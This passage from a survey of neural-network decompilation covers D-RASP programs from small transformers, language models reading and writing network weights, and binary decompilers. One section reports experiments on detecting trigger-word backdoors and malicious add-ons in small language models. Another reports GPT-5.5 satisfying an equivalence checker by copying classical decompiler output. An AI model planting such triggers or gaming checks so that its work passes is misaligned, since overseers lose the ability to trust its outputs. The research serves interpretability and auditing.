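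The two ends of the string need special treatment. At the separator, there is no earlier copy to continue from, so `special_op` searches `a1` for the start marker instead. It finds the marker at position 1 and fetches "c". At position 7, the current token is "d", and the only match is position 4, which holds the separator. The separator is never a correct output, so the bias in line 6 shifts the output to the end marker.

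Lines 3 and 4 describe an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The Transformer Program for strings of letters and digits used the same two steps. Zhou and colleagues had already built a RASP-L program for this task around an induction head and suggested that this was why networks generalize so well. Here the decompiler found the same method in a trained network.

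The program also shows why repeated tokens cause trouble. In the string "cacd", "c" is followed once by "a" and once by "d", so the second head would attend to both places and return a mixture of the two.

ACDC and similar tools return a circuit, a graph of connections. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit for this task would need a connection from every position to the output, because the right token could be anywhere. The circuit would also apply to only one input length. The program handles all positions and lengths with a single `aggregate`.

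Variations on the task produced related programs. To copy a string backwards, the network finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and fetches the token before it. When tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not, the network has to match on pairs. The researchers decompiled one such network at two points in training. The earlier program adds two scores, one for matching each token of the pair. The later one uses an MLP to build a variable with a separate coordinate for every combination of three tokens, more than 4,000 coordinates. Both worked on long inputs, so training had replaced a simple method with a more complicated one without noticeably improving the network.

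### Programs that still need interpretation

Some short programs do most of their computation in an unnamed component. For example, one network learned strings of brackets nested up to four deep, and at each step had to output every token that could legally come next. Its program averages all the tokens so far, passes the result through one MLP, and uses the MLP's output as the scores for the next token.

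An average contains frequencies rather than counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so dividing by its frequency recovers the counts. After "((", the frequency of the start marker is 1/3 and that of opening brackets is 2/3, so the depth is 2. The MLP allows another opening bracket when the depth is below four, a closing bracket when it is above zero, and the end of the string when it is zero. No primitive matched this MLP, so the researchers worked out the rule from samples of its behaviour.

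The five-line sorting program relies on a table of scores for pairs of numbers. The scores are highest when the key is slightly larger than the query, so the head mostly attends to the next number in the sorted list. An MLP then keeps only the strongest candidate. If no larger number exists, the attention spreads out and the MLP outputs the end marker. The pattern is easy to see in a heat map of the table, but the table covers 150 numbers and has more than 22,000 entries.

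Across all the programs in the paper, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the MLPs. The number of lines therefore understates how much a reader has to examine. The tables are easier to interpret than ordinary weight matrices because their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions.

### Which networks could be decompiled

The networks had up to four layers, four heads per layer and 256 coordinates. The researchers trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a network as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right.

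| Tasks | Decompiled, if the network generalized | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were addition, parity and copying with repeats. These are the same three tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had found no short program. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as the nested brackets.

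These figures describe the network that generalized best on each task, chosen from networks trained with 108 combinations of settings. The researchers also examined some worse networks. A four-layer network for copying distinct tokens was perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but got only 8% right on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens, and they could not decompile it. They also could not decompile an early version of the successful two-layer network, which at that stage got 81% of the longest inputs right.

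A further experiment makes the link look less strict. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the researchers fixed the settings and trained ten networks from different random starting weights. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but these were not the same 56. The two numbers differ on three tasks:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, with no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
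| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

At least three networks therefore generalized without yielding a program, and at least three others did the reverse. The programs were fairly stable. The ten networks for the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten produced the same program.

### What a failed decompilation shows

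Huang and colleagues regard the method's failures on networks that don't generalize as a finding about transformers. They think such a network relies on many entangled rules of thumb, so it has no short program to extract. Alternatively, a short program could exist and the method could be missing it.

The comparison uses inputs of up to 150 tokens, and about two-thirds of them are longer than anything in training. The program has to match the network on these longer inputs too, including any mistakes the network makes. A program that matched perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens but never on longer ones would score only about 33%.

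The researchers checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs. When they compared outputs only up to 50 tokens, three of the six became decompilable. The other three still had a match accuracy close to zero after the researchers made layer normalization linear. So at least some networks that fail on long inputs follow a compact program on short ones. Huang and colleagues reply that such a program would not explain why the network fails on longer inputs, since it stops matching the network where the failures begin.

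A short program can also fail predictably when it doesn't generalize. The parity networks of Shaw and colleagues behaved as if they counted the 1s and looked up the answer in a table that ended at the largest count seen in training. In D-RASP, that method would take one `aggregate` and one `element_wise_op`. The parity network tested here cannot show whether the decompiler would find this method, because the network answered only 94% correctly even on the training lengths.

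Huang and colleagues say that they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. The threshold is stricter for long outputs, because a single wrong token makes the whole output count as a mismatch. If errors are independent, 90% agreement on a 75-token copy means that about 99.9% of tokens agree. For a task with a one-token answer, one answer in ten may differ.

The threshold applies to the pruned program, and naming its parts afterwards can lower the score again. One program for the interleaved strings fell from 92% to 80%, and one of the two counting programs fell from 94% to 86%. For each task, a program from another network stayed above 90%.

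The simplification can also make a program more accurate than its network. When no primitive fits a table, the researchers retrain the table on the task's correct answers rather than the network's, stopping if match accuracy drops too far. The effect is probably small because most of these networks were already nearly perfect.

Layer normalization is a more serious limit. For five formal languages, the networks got every test string right, even at 150 tokens, but could not be decompiled because a constant could not replace the divisor in layer normalization. One of these was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. Networks for depths of two, four and twelve all yielded programs that used much the same method, so a short program probably exists for depth three too. The failed decompilation doesn't show whether this network learned a different method or uses the same one and relies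 on the divisor to carry it out.

Another of the five fits the theory better. Its strings end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s, and C-RASP cannot express that rule. The network still scored perfectly, but Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the test strings were easy.

They accept that the method can miss a short program when layer normalization matters, but they consider this uncommon in networks that generalize. However, layer normalization prevented decompilation in 5 of the 22 tasks with such networks. They also pruned the networks they could not decompile while keeping the original layer normalization, and most still needed a large share of their connections. This supports the idea that these networks' calculations are tangled, but only indirectly, because a network can spread a simple calculation over many redundant connections.

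The method also depends on how a network represents positions. The `pos` variable comes from the learned position vectors that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream. In newer models that rotate the queries and keys, the attention score for two tokens changes with the distance between them, so one fixed table can't describe it. Huang and colleagues chose learned position vectors because the theory of length generalization is most developed for them, and they note that many of their programs never use `pos`.

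All of these networks were small, and each learned a single task. Pruning in stages made a four-layer network manageable, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a network with dozens of layers. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

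## Language models that read weights and write code

The decompilers described so far follow a fixed procedure or learn from many examples of weights paired with programs. A general-purpose language model can instead be given a network's weights as text and try to work out what they do. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could do this for small networks. The paper uses the term weight-space programming for reading and changing weights by reasoning about them, without a training loop. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra had no special training for this task, unlike the reader that Kabra and colleagues trained on a new transformer at every step.

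Their simplest test used four networks trained to play small versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each network has 17,253 weights, two hidden layers of 32 units and 500 inputs, each of which represents one kind of object in one cell. Astra received a prompt containing the network's weights and labels for the kinds of object ("agent", "moving objects" and so on), and had to name the game the network played. It named all four games without access to tools.

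Other tests gave Astra more help, as Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out a day later:

| Networks | Weights in each | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four game players | 17,253 | Weights as text | Named every game |
| Three image generators | 23,824 | Weights as text | Named every shape |
| Middle layers of three small language models | 7.2 million | Weights and Python | Named the training language and found the heads that copy earlier text |
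| Pairs of Gemma 3 models, one trained to flatter users | 270 million | Weights and Python | Failed in all four attempts |
| The same pairs | 270 million | Also attention patterns on texts it chose | Picked the flatterer in three of three pairs |

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, asked for a program that plays the game, which requires much more than naming it.

### The Breakout decompilation

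The network they chose had never been trained. Takehi and colleagues had also given Astra the source code of a game and asked it to write the weights of a network that plays the game, in a single reply and without test runs. The Breakout network that Astra wrote has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero.

Goworek and colleagues asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, to translate this network into Python. Each worked alone and was given the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. Their instructions allowed them to analyse the weights in Python but not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. Nothing enforced these limits, but another AI agent checked afterwards and found no breach. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six.

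Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and their average score over 1,000 games equalled the network's.

The two models also gave the same account of how the network plays. Only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. In outline, the strategy is:

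```python
def move(ball, trail, paddle):
    direction = heading(ball, trail)
    target = landing_column(ball, direction)   # allows for bounces
    if target < paddle:
        return "left"
    if target > paddle:
        return "right"
    return "stay"
```

The bricks do not appear in it. Neither model found any connection from the bricks to the paddle, so the network scores by never missing the ball and does not aim. This account agrees with the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights. That is better evidence of faithfulness than is available for most decompilers, because they usually have no description from the author to check against.

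Because the game's source code might have revealed the answer, Goworek and colleagues repeated the test without telling the models anything about the game. Both models again wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs on every board. They worked out that the inputs form a 10-by-10 grid, and Opus also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

The decompiled programs also reproduced the networks' mistakes. The researchers had the same two models decompile Breakout networks written by three other language models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1 points, and the programs matched their moves in every state tested.

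### Why written weights decompile easily

A network written by a language model starts as a program. The model decides on a strategy, assigns a job to each hidden unit and picks weights to do it, much as Tracr does by fixed rules. The order in which models gained these skills supports this, since they could state a strategy before they could compile it into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31.

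The weights themselves look different from trained ones:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

A unit with large weights acts like a switch. Suppose a unit computes tanh(w × d), where d is the number of columns between the paddle and the landing point. With w = 1,000, the output is −1, 0 or 1 for any whole number d, so an if-statement can replace the unit exactly. With w = 0.3, the output is 0.29, 0.54 or 0.72 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Later units can use these differences, so a program that kept only the direction would lose information. A trained unit also usually combines d with hundreds of other inputs.

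In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found that networks written by language models for 20 unpublished games also resembled programs. When the models designed their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". Ordinary programs by the same models played the games better. In a fixed architecture, the networks written by the best model solved 56% of the episodes on new levels, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100%. Training the best model's designs from random weights did not produce similar networks, and the trained networks solved 1% of the episodes.

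Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on recognizing handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules. Astra had to write the weights in one reply without seeing any images. It designed a first layer of crude detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and a second layer that compared their outputs with several imagined versions of each digit. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. They did well on 0s and 1s but recognized only about a fifth of the 9s. A simple method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size as Astra's got 96.7%.

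The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other two methods used 60,000 images. Still, Astra's network contains a strategy that someone could write down, and that strategy accounts for about half the digits. A decompiler would have to work out from the weights how the trained network recognizes the rest, because the model reading them has no ready-made program to look for.

### Reading networks that came from training

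Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of each of the four trained players three times, and both models named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, accuracy fell to chance, so the models were using the weights.

Most of what they used is in the first layer. During training, a weight changes only when its input is active. If the paddle never enters a cell, the weights from "agent in that cell" keep their small starting values. The size of the weights leaving each input is therefore a record of where objects appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, made this visible in three lines of Python, by computing

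heat = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

for the 32 weights leaving each input. Plotted on the grid, the agent's heat in Breakout is a line along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognize. Goedecke thinks that most people could name at least three of the four games from these pictures.

To test whether Astra reads more than the picture shows, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT team had not used, including two they invented themselves. They asked Astra about each network three times.

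| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a falling asteroid onto a spaceship that shoots at it | Move down past moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row | That the ship fires the hazards; it called the game Frogger every time |
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous; the game's name | How the player hits a mole |
| Shoot at targets above and below from a fixed row | The layout and, in one answer of three, that "up" and "down" fire | That a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player |

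Some of these misses are excusable, since a network that plays a game need not encode all of its rules. The error on Whac-A-Mole is more telling, because any program that matched the network would need the rule that Astra got wrong. In this version, the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" while standing on it. Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and "do nothing" as the action the network avoids.

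*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) used networks that take no image as input. They play full Atari games by reading the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which are not arranged in a grid. Claude Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. However, researchers have published lists of which byte stores which object in many Atari games, and Kundu found that these lists mattered.

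Other answers in Kundu's study were closer to guesses, with Opus often filling in the training data from memory. Opus said "English" in all 15 runs on small language models, although one of the three models had learned Python code and another Japanese in Latin letters. For networks that solve simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, 47 of 56 answers named the standard benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network. Opus could still find structure in the weights. It found the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 language runs and recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained. When also given the vocabulary, it picked the flattering Gemma model in all six runs, where Astra had failed.

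An experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* distinguishes more clearly between the structure a model finds in weights and what it remembers. It used small image classifiers, including some trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes. In the standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the others are animals. Opus 5.5 noticed from the signs of the last layer's weights that the outputs fall into these two groups. The researcher then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the new grouping but interpreted the outputs by the standard order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs.

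### Poisoned language models

An auditor might not need a program if the model reading the weights could find a hidden behaviour. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models, each with 190 million weights, and poisoned some of the models so that a trigger word would make them write gibberish. Astra received one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to identify the poisoned one without using Python.

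Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. When the poison came only at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, a score that coin flips would match or beat about one time in six. In a separate test with small add-ons that change a model's personality, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. If the malicious add-on showed its behaviour only in response to a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

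No run found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do. Astra reached its 10 correct answers by mistaking a few rarely used tokens for the trigger, because they had been trained in one model but not in the other. That difference probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra could detect that something odd had happened to the model but could not identify what it was. Detecting this is still useful for deciding what to inspect next.

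### Two benchmarks

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks, 10 of which test how well language models read weights. The models may use Python but may not run the network. They have to identify the task a network learned, locate induction heads in a transformer, or say what fine-tuning taught a model. The benchmark rotates and reorders the weights in ways that leave behaviour unchanged, so that models can't rely on remembered positions. On the reading tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.47. Each task was run only once or twice, so small differences mean little. Runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them.

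*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) directly compares written and trained weights in a larger benchmark of 1,461 problems that involve reading, repairing, merging or building small networks. Astra, which could use Python and run a network up to 50 times, solved 83% of the problems, including all 478 on networks that a program had constructed. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights.

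One of the constructed networks is a recurrent network of about 20 units that contains six counters, and the task is to find how many steps pass before each output starts to repeat. Two counters with periods of 4 and 9 steps repeat together every 36 steps. With six counters, the answer can exceed ten trillion steps, but a permitted run covers only 1,024. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 problems of this kind without running any of the networks, although the researchers had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design.

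On the reading problems, Astra was right 60 times out of 60 when the answer followed from the weights, either alone or with a stated statistical assumption. It was right only 65 times out of 126 when the answer depended on how the network would treat real images that Astra had not seen. One such problem is to match a classifier's shuffled outputs to dog and cat breeds. These rates exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made the problems harder until Astra began to fail. Trained weights alone were not a great obstacle, since across all operations Astra failed only 6% of the problems that had trained weights but did not depend on unseen data.

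The gap may also close quickly. On 30 of the problems that Astra found hardest, Astra solved 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. On the 15 that involved unseen photographs, Astra solved 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 14.

### The dispute over "native" reading

Takehi and colleagues say that language models can "natively" read and write weights, "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Critics objected within days on three grounds.

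Honnibal objects that the phrase covers two unrelated skills. Astra worked from raw numbers only on networks of up to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python. In the most publicized one, which raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, it also ran the model on practice problems. Astra used different methods for the two kinds of task, so doing well at both doesn't show one deep understanding of weights.

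Goedecke argues that a good human researcher could do all of it. Astra used a known method to repair the small model: it wrote some texts that made the model repeat itself and some that didn't, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and trimmed those weights. Goedecke considers working out the heatmap without a computer a feat of mental arithmetic rather than of research.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the MIT team for releasing complete logs but thought the evidence for reading was thin, because it consisted of four correct games and three correct shapes, on networks whose outer layers look almost like pictures. Maier considered the copying heads the strongest part of the reading tests on language models, because Astra's list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. But Astra had used a method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021.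 Maier also argued that writing a network shows skill at turning an algorithm into weights but is little evidence of an ability to understand trained weights.

The first two objections matter less for decompilation. Someone who wants a program has no reason to forbid Python, and the models in the Breakout test used it. The work also doesn't have to be superhuman, since four minutes of competent human-style analysis would be valuable on networks that nobody has time to study. The evidence is also mixed on which models can do "native" reading. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got three correct answers out of three from a model small enough for a laptop, but Goworek and colleagues asked the same model 132 times and got 50 correct answers.

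Maier's most serious objection is the one about written networks, and later studies support it. The best evidence against it is that Astra and Opus both found copying heads in trained transformers with millions of weights. However, they used a published method to identify one familiar part, and the rest of the network remains unexplained.

### No trained network has become code this way

None of these studies reports a language model turning a densely trained network into code that matches it. All four networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled came from language models. For the networks trained to play their three new games, they asked only for descriptions, not programs. The answers in WeightBench and the benchmark of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani are labels, numbers and edited weights, not programs that reproduce a trained network.

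The experiment would require few resources. A researcher could train a Breakout player in the usual way, give its weights to the same two models under the same rules, and count how often the resulting programs choose the same move as the network. The models would probably need to simplify the network first, as MIPS does by tidying weights and Huang and colleagues do by pruning. A model with Python could write ordinary code for either step, but Huang and colleagues' pruning requires running the network, which the rules of the Breakout test forbade.

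## What decompiling ordinary software teaches

Engineers have been turning machine code back into source code since the 1960s. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the work from Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac decompiler to today's language models. Engineers have had decades to learn which mistakes decompilers make and which tests catch them. How much of this applies to neural networks depends on how closely trained weights resemble machine code.

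### What a compiler throws away

Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, use this small C function as an example:

```c
void createDimensions(int *arr, int size) {
    int x = 1, y;
    while (1) {
        if (x == size) { y = 1; break; }
        y = size / x;                    // drops the remainder
        if (x >= y) {
            if (x * y == size) break;
        }
        x++;
    }
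    arr[0] = x; arr[1] = y;
}
```

It splits `size` into two whole factors that are as close together as possible. For 12 it stores 4 and 3, and for 7 it stores 7 and 1. An optimizing compiler produces roughly these instructions (the comments are added here):

```
        mov  ecx, 1          ; ecx = 1
        cmp  esi, 1
        je   one             ; if esi is 1, skip the loop
loop:   mov  eax, esi
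        cdq
        idiv ecx             ; eax = esi / ecx
        cmp  eax, ecx
        jg   next
        mov  edx, eax
        imul edx, ecx        ; edx = eax * ecx
        cmp  edx, esi
        je   done
next:   add  ecx, 1
        cmp  esi, ecx
        jne  loop
one:    mov  eax, 1
done:   mov  [rdi], ecx      ; store the two results
        mov  [rdi+4], eax
        ret
```

The variable names are gone, leaving only the registers `ecx`, `eax`, `esi` and `rdi`. The type of `arr` is also gone. An array of two integers has the same memory layout as a record with two integer fields, such as a width and a height, so both compile to these instructions. The loop's structure has also changed. The source tests `x == size` at the top of an endless loop, whereas the machine code tests it once before the loop and then at the bottom of each pass.

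### From machine code back to C

Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, turns the instructions into code like this:

```c
void FUN_00101140(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1, iVar2 = 1;
    if (param_2 != 1) {
        do {
            iVar1 = param_2 / iVar2;
            if (iVar1 <= iVar2 && param_2 == iVar1 * iVar2)
                goto LAB_0010116e;
            iVar2++;
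        } while (iVar2 != param_2);
    }
    iVar1 = 1;
LAB_0010116e:
    *param_1 = iVar2;
    param_1[1] = iVar1;
}
```

Classical decompilers like Ghidra work in stages, an arrangement that goes back to Cristina Cifuentes's research in the 1990s:

- **Disassembly** splits the bytes into instructions. Ghidra then rewrites these in a simpler internal language that is the same for every type of processor.
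- **Control-flow recovery** groups the instructions into blocks that always run from start to finish, and records which block can follow which.
- **Data-flow analysis** follows each value from where the program computes it to where the program uses it. Here `eax` holds a quotient on one path and the constant 1 on another, but both reach the same store instruction, so they become one variable, `iVar1`.
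- **Type recovery** looks at how the program uses each value. The function writes four bytes at the address in `rdi` and four more just after it, which suggests a pointer to integers.
- **Structuring** turns jumps into loops and conditions. The backward jump becomes a `do … while` loop. The jump to `done` leaves the loop and skips a line, which no standard construct expresses, so Ghidra writes a `goto`.

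Researchers have worked on that last problem for years. The decompiler DREAM restructures the code to avoid `goto` altogether, while SAILR identifies jumps that the compiler introduced and undoes only those changes.

### Names are guesses

Ghidra writes `param_1` because the machine code contains no evidence for a better name, so finding one takes outside knowledge. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) relies on programmers writing similar code in similar situations, which means a model trained on enough code can predict a probable name.

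Neural decompilers extend this idea to the whole function. They translate assembly code into C or, more often, rewrite the output of a classical decompiler. Researchers can compile open-source programs to get as many training pairs as they need, much as others compiled programs with Tracr to train decompilers for transformers.

For the example function, Shypula and colleagues' system, Decaf, wrote correct code and named the function `get_shape`. The code stores its results in a record called `image_t`, with fields `cols` and `rows`, but nothing in the machine code concerns images. A reader can't tell from the decompiled code which parts Decaf recovered and which it made up.

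### Code that runs can still be wrong

An earlier neural decompiler, LLM4Decompile, produced this version:

```c
void SplitBij(int *r, int n) {
    int i, j;
    for (i = 1; i != n; i++) {
        j = n / i;
        if (i >= j) break;
    }
    r[0] = i; r[1] = n / i;
}
```

This version is the most readable of the three, but it leaves out the check that the two numbers multiply to `n`. For 10, it stores 3 and 3, while the original stores 5 and 2. The two functions agree only when `n` is a square or the product of two consecutive numbers. This is true of 19 of the numbers from 1 to 100, including 12, 16 and 20, so testing only those three would not reveal the error.

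In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) measured how often tests miss such errors. They used a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs designed to reach as much of a program as possible, to compare each decompiled function with its original. Of the 12,133 functions that had passed every test in their benchmark, 4.9% behaved differently on the fuzzer's inputs.

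They also compared Ghidra's raw output with LLM4Decompile's rewriting of it on 291 functions from real software libraries. The rewriting raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that matched the original on every input from 74% to 62%. When Ghidra cannot determine a type, it leaves a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which often stops the code from compiling. A language model tends to replace the placeholder with an invented type, field or function. Across the systems tested, compiled functions containing such an invention diverged from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for those without one.

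This matters most for security. Of 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, 25 no longer crashed on the input that exposes the flaw after LLM4Decompile had decompiled them. An auditor who read or tested only the decompiled code could conclude that the original program was safe.

### Scores in 2026

The usual score for neural decompilers is re-executability, the share of functions whose decompiled code compiles, runs and passes a set of tests. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares eight systems on 45,000 samples, and Agent4Decompile did best. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) introduces SymDec, which uses a language model to repair Ghidra's output. The table compares these two systems with Decaf.

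| System | C functions tested | Passed all tests | Passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 500, each compiled 90 ways | 58% | 22% recompiled to identical machine code |
| Decaf | 1,000, optimized | 84% | 71% recompiled to identical machine code |
| SymDec | 120, each compiled 8 ways | 97% | 57% showed no difference in a complete symbolic comparison |

The systems can't be ranked from these rows because the test sets differ. SymDec's 97% is also inflated, because its language model was given the results of the same ten tests while making repairs.

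The symbolic comparison is harder to pass. SymDec runs the original and the recompiled program on symbols instead of numbers. For each path through the code, this gives a condition on the inputs and a formula for the output. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies the conditions of one path from each program but makes their outputs differ. If it finds one, SymDec runs both programs on that input to confirm the difference.

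For example, this can find an error in a decompiled function that checks whether a request fits inside a block of memory. The function adds the request's offset to its length and compares the sum with the size of the block. If the offset is 4,294,967,295 and the length is 1, the 32-bit sum wraps around to 0, and the decompiled function accepts a request that the original rejects.

The comparison found differences in 4.5% of the first candidates to pass all ten tests, while fuzzing found them in 2.4%. Most of the gap between 97% and 57% comes from comparisons that hit a time or other limit. Only about 1% of the final programs had a known difference.

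### Choosing and checking candidates

A neural decompiler can produce many different answers for the same function, so Decaf generates 32 candidates, compiles each one and discards those that don't compile. If a candidate compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original, apart from addresses that the linker fills in later, Decaf picks it. Otherwise a second language model compares each candidate's machine code with the original's and picks the closest match.

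On optimized functions, this raised the share that passed the tests from 59.1% to 83.9%. A perfect choice among the 32 would have given 88.3%, so Decaf usually picks a correct candidate when there is one. For the example function, two candidates differed from the original by the same number of bytes. The second model ranked the correct one higher, apparently because the other had no division inside its loop.

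Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) built Faultless, a tool that tries to prove that a neural decompiler's code is equivalent to a classical decompiler's output. It executes both functions on symbols instead of specific values, and checks that they return the same value, leave the same contents in memory, and call other functions with the same arguments under the same conditions. It handles loops by induction, pairing each loop in one function with a loop in the other and showing that if their variables are equal at the start of a pass, they are equal at the end.

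Faultless returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", and it often returns the latter even for correct code. Given original functions and their classical decompilations, which should be equivalent, it proved equivalence for 51% of unoptimized pairs and 43 to 45% of optimized ones. False approvals are rarer. Of 881 functions from a neural decompiler, it wrongly reported five as equivalent, which is under 1% of the total but about 7% of the incorrect functions for which it returned a verdict.

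A language model can also use Faultless's reports to correct its decompiled code. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decompiled a hash-table lookup but replaced a function call with direct access to an array, which skipped the checks inside that function. Faultless reported the missing call, and GPT-5.5 restored it.

### When exactness costs readability

With up to three rounds of such feedback, Faultless could prove 92.1% of GPT-5.5's unoptimized functions equivalent to the classical output, up from 73.5%. But the share it could prove equivalent to the original source barely rose, from 55.9% to 58.2%. GPT-5.5 often satisfied the checker by copying the classical decompiler, for instance by changing `root->left` back to `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, and sometimes its final answer was almost identical to the classical output it was supposed to improve.

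Kohli and colleagues saw a milder form of this. After one round of compiler feedback, about a quarter more functions passed their tests, but the gain in readability over Ghidra's output shrank by 18%.

Accuracy and readability do not always conflict. Decaf's search made its code more accurate and also slightly closer to the original source text. The search chose the most accurate candidate from a model trained to write natural code, so it did not reward the model for writing less readable code, as feedback that measures only correctness can.

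Readability is also hard to measure. In the surveys for the decompiler *dewolf* (2022), participants had no general preference about the number of variables, their types or how the decompiler restructured the code.

### Knowing the compiler

Decaf's results depend on using the same compiler as the original programmer. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled the candidates with Clang instead of GCC, no candidate matched the original byte for byte, and the share of correct functions fell from 83.9% to about 70%.

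Familiarity with the source language matters even more. Kohli and colleagues translated 50 C functions into five other languages, compiled them, and asked a language model to recover each program in the language it was compiled from. With one round of compiler feedback, 59% of the C programs passed their tests, compared with 16% for Go, 11% for Fortran and 1% for Rust. Many of the C++ and Rust programs compiled, but the test code could not call them correctly. Asking for C instead gave better results for every language except Go, so the best language for a decompiled program may differ from the one it was written in.

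### Reading one part at a time

Analysts seldom read a whole program. According to Dramko and colleagues, they often begin with a quick scan and then pick the part that looks most promising. Binaries can be so large that running a neural decompiler on all of the code would be impractical.

Analysts also accept some errors in exchange for readable code. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), one participant preferred the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays to raw machine code because it "is only wrong in specific ways". When its output seemed to contain an infinite loop, the participant suspected the decompiler, since programmers rarely write anything so odd. Analysts can catch such errors because classical decompilers make familiar kinds of mistake. `SplitBij` looks like normal code, so it would not raise the same suspicion.

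### Where networks differ from binaries

Engineers compile neural networks into binaries to make them run faster on particular hardware. In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) recovered the layers, connections and weights nearly identical to the originals from such binaries, and the result could be compiled again into a program that behaved the same. This is a complete success by the standards of software decompilation, but it yields only an architecture and a set of weights, which are the input to Huang and colleagues' translation into D-RASP.

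A binary usually had a source program, so researchers can compare the decompiled code with the original. An ordinarily trained network never had one, so its variables have no original names to recover. Networks compiled by Tracr or written by a language model are exceptions, since they started from a program or a plan. When a trained network is decompiled, each name in the resulting program is a claim about what some quantity represents, and experiments on the network have to test it. Invented names are therefore at least as dangerous as in software. Claude Opus 5.5 made much the same mistake as Decaf did with `image_t` when it labelled a classifier's rearranged outputs from memory.

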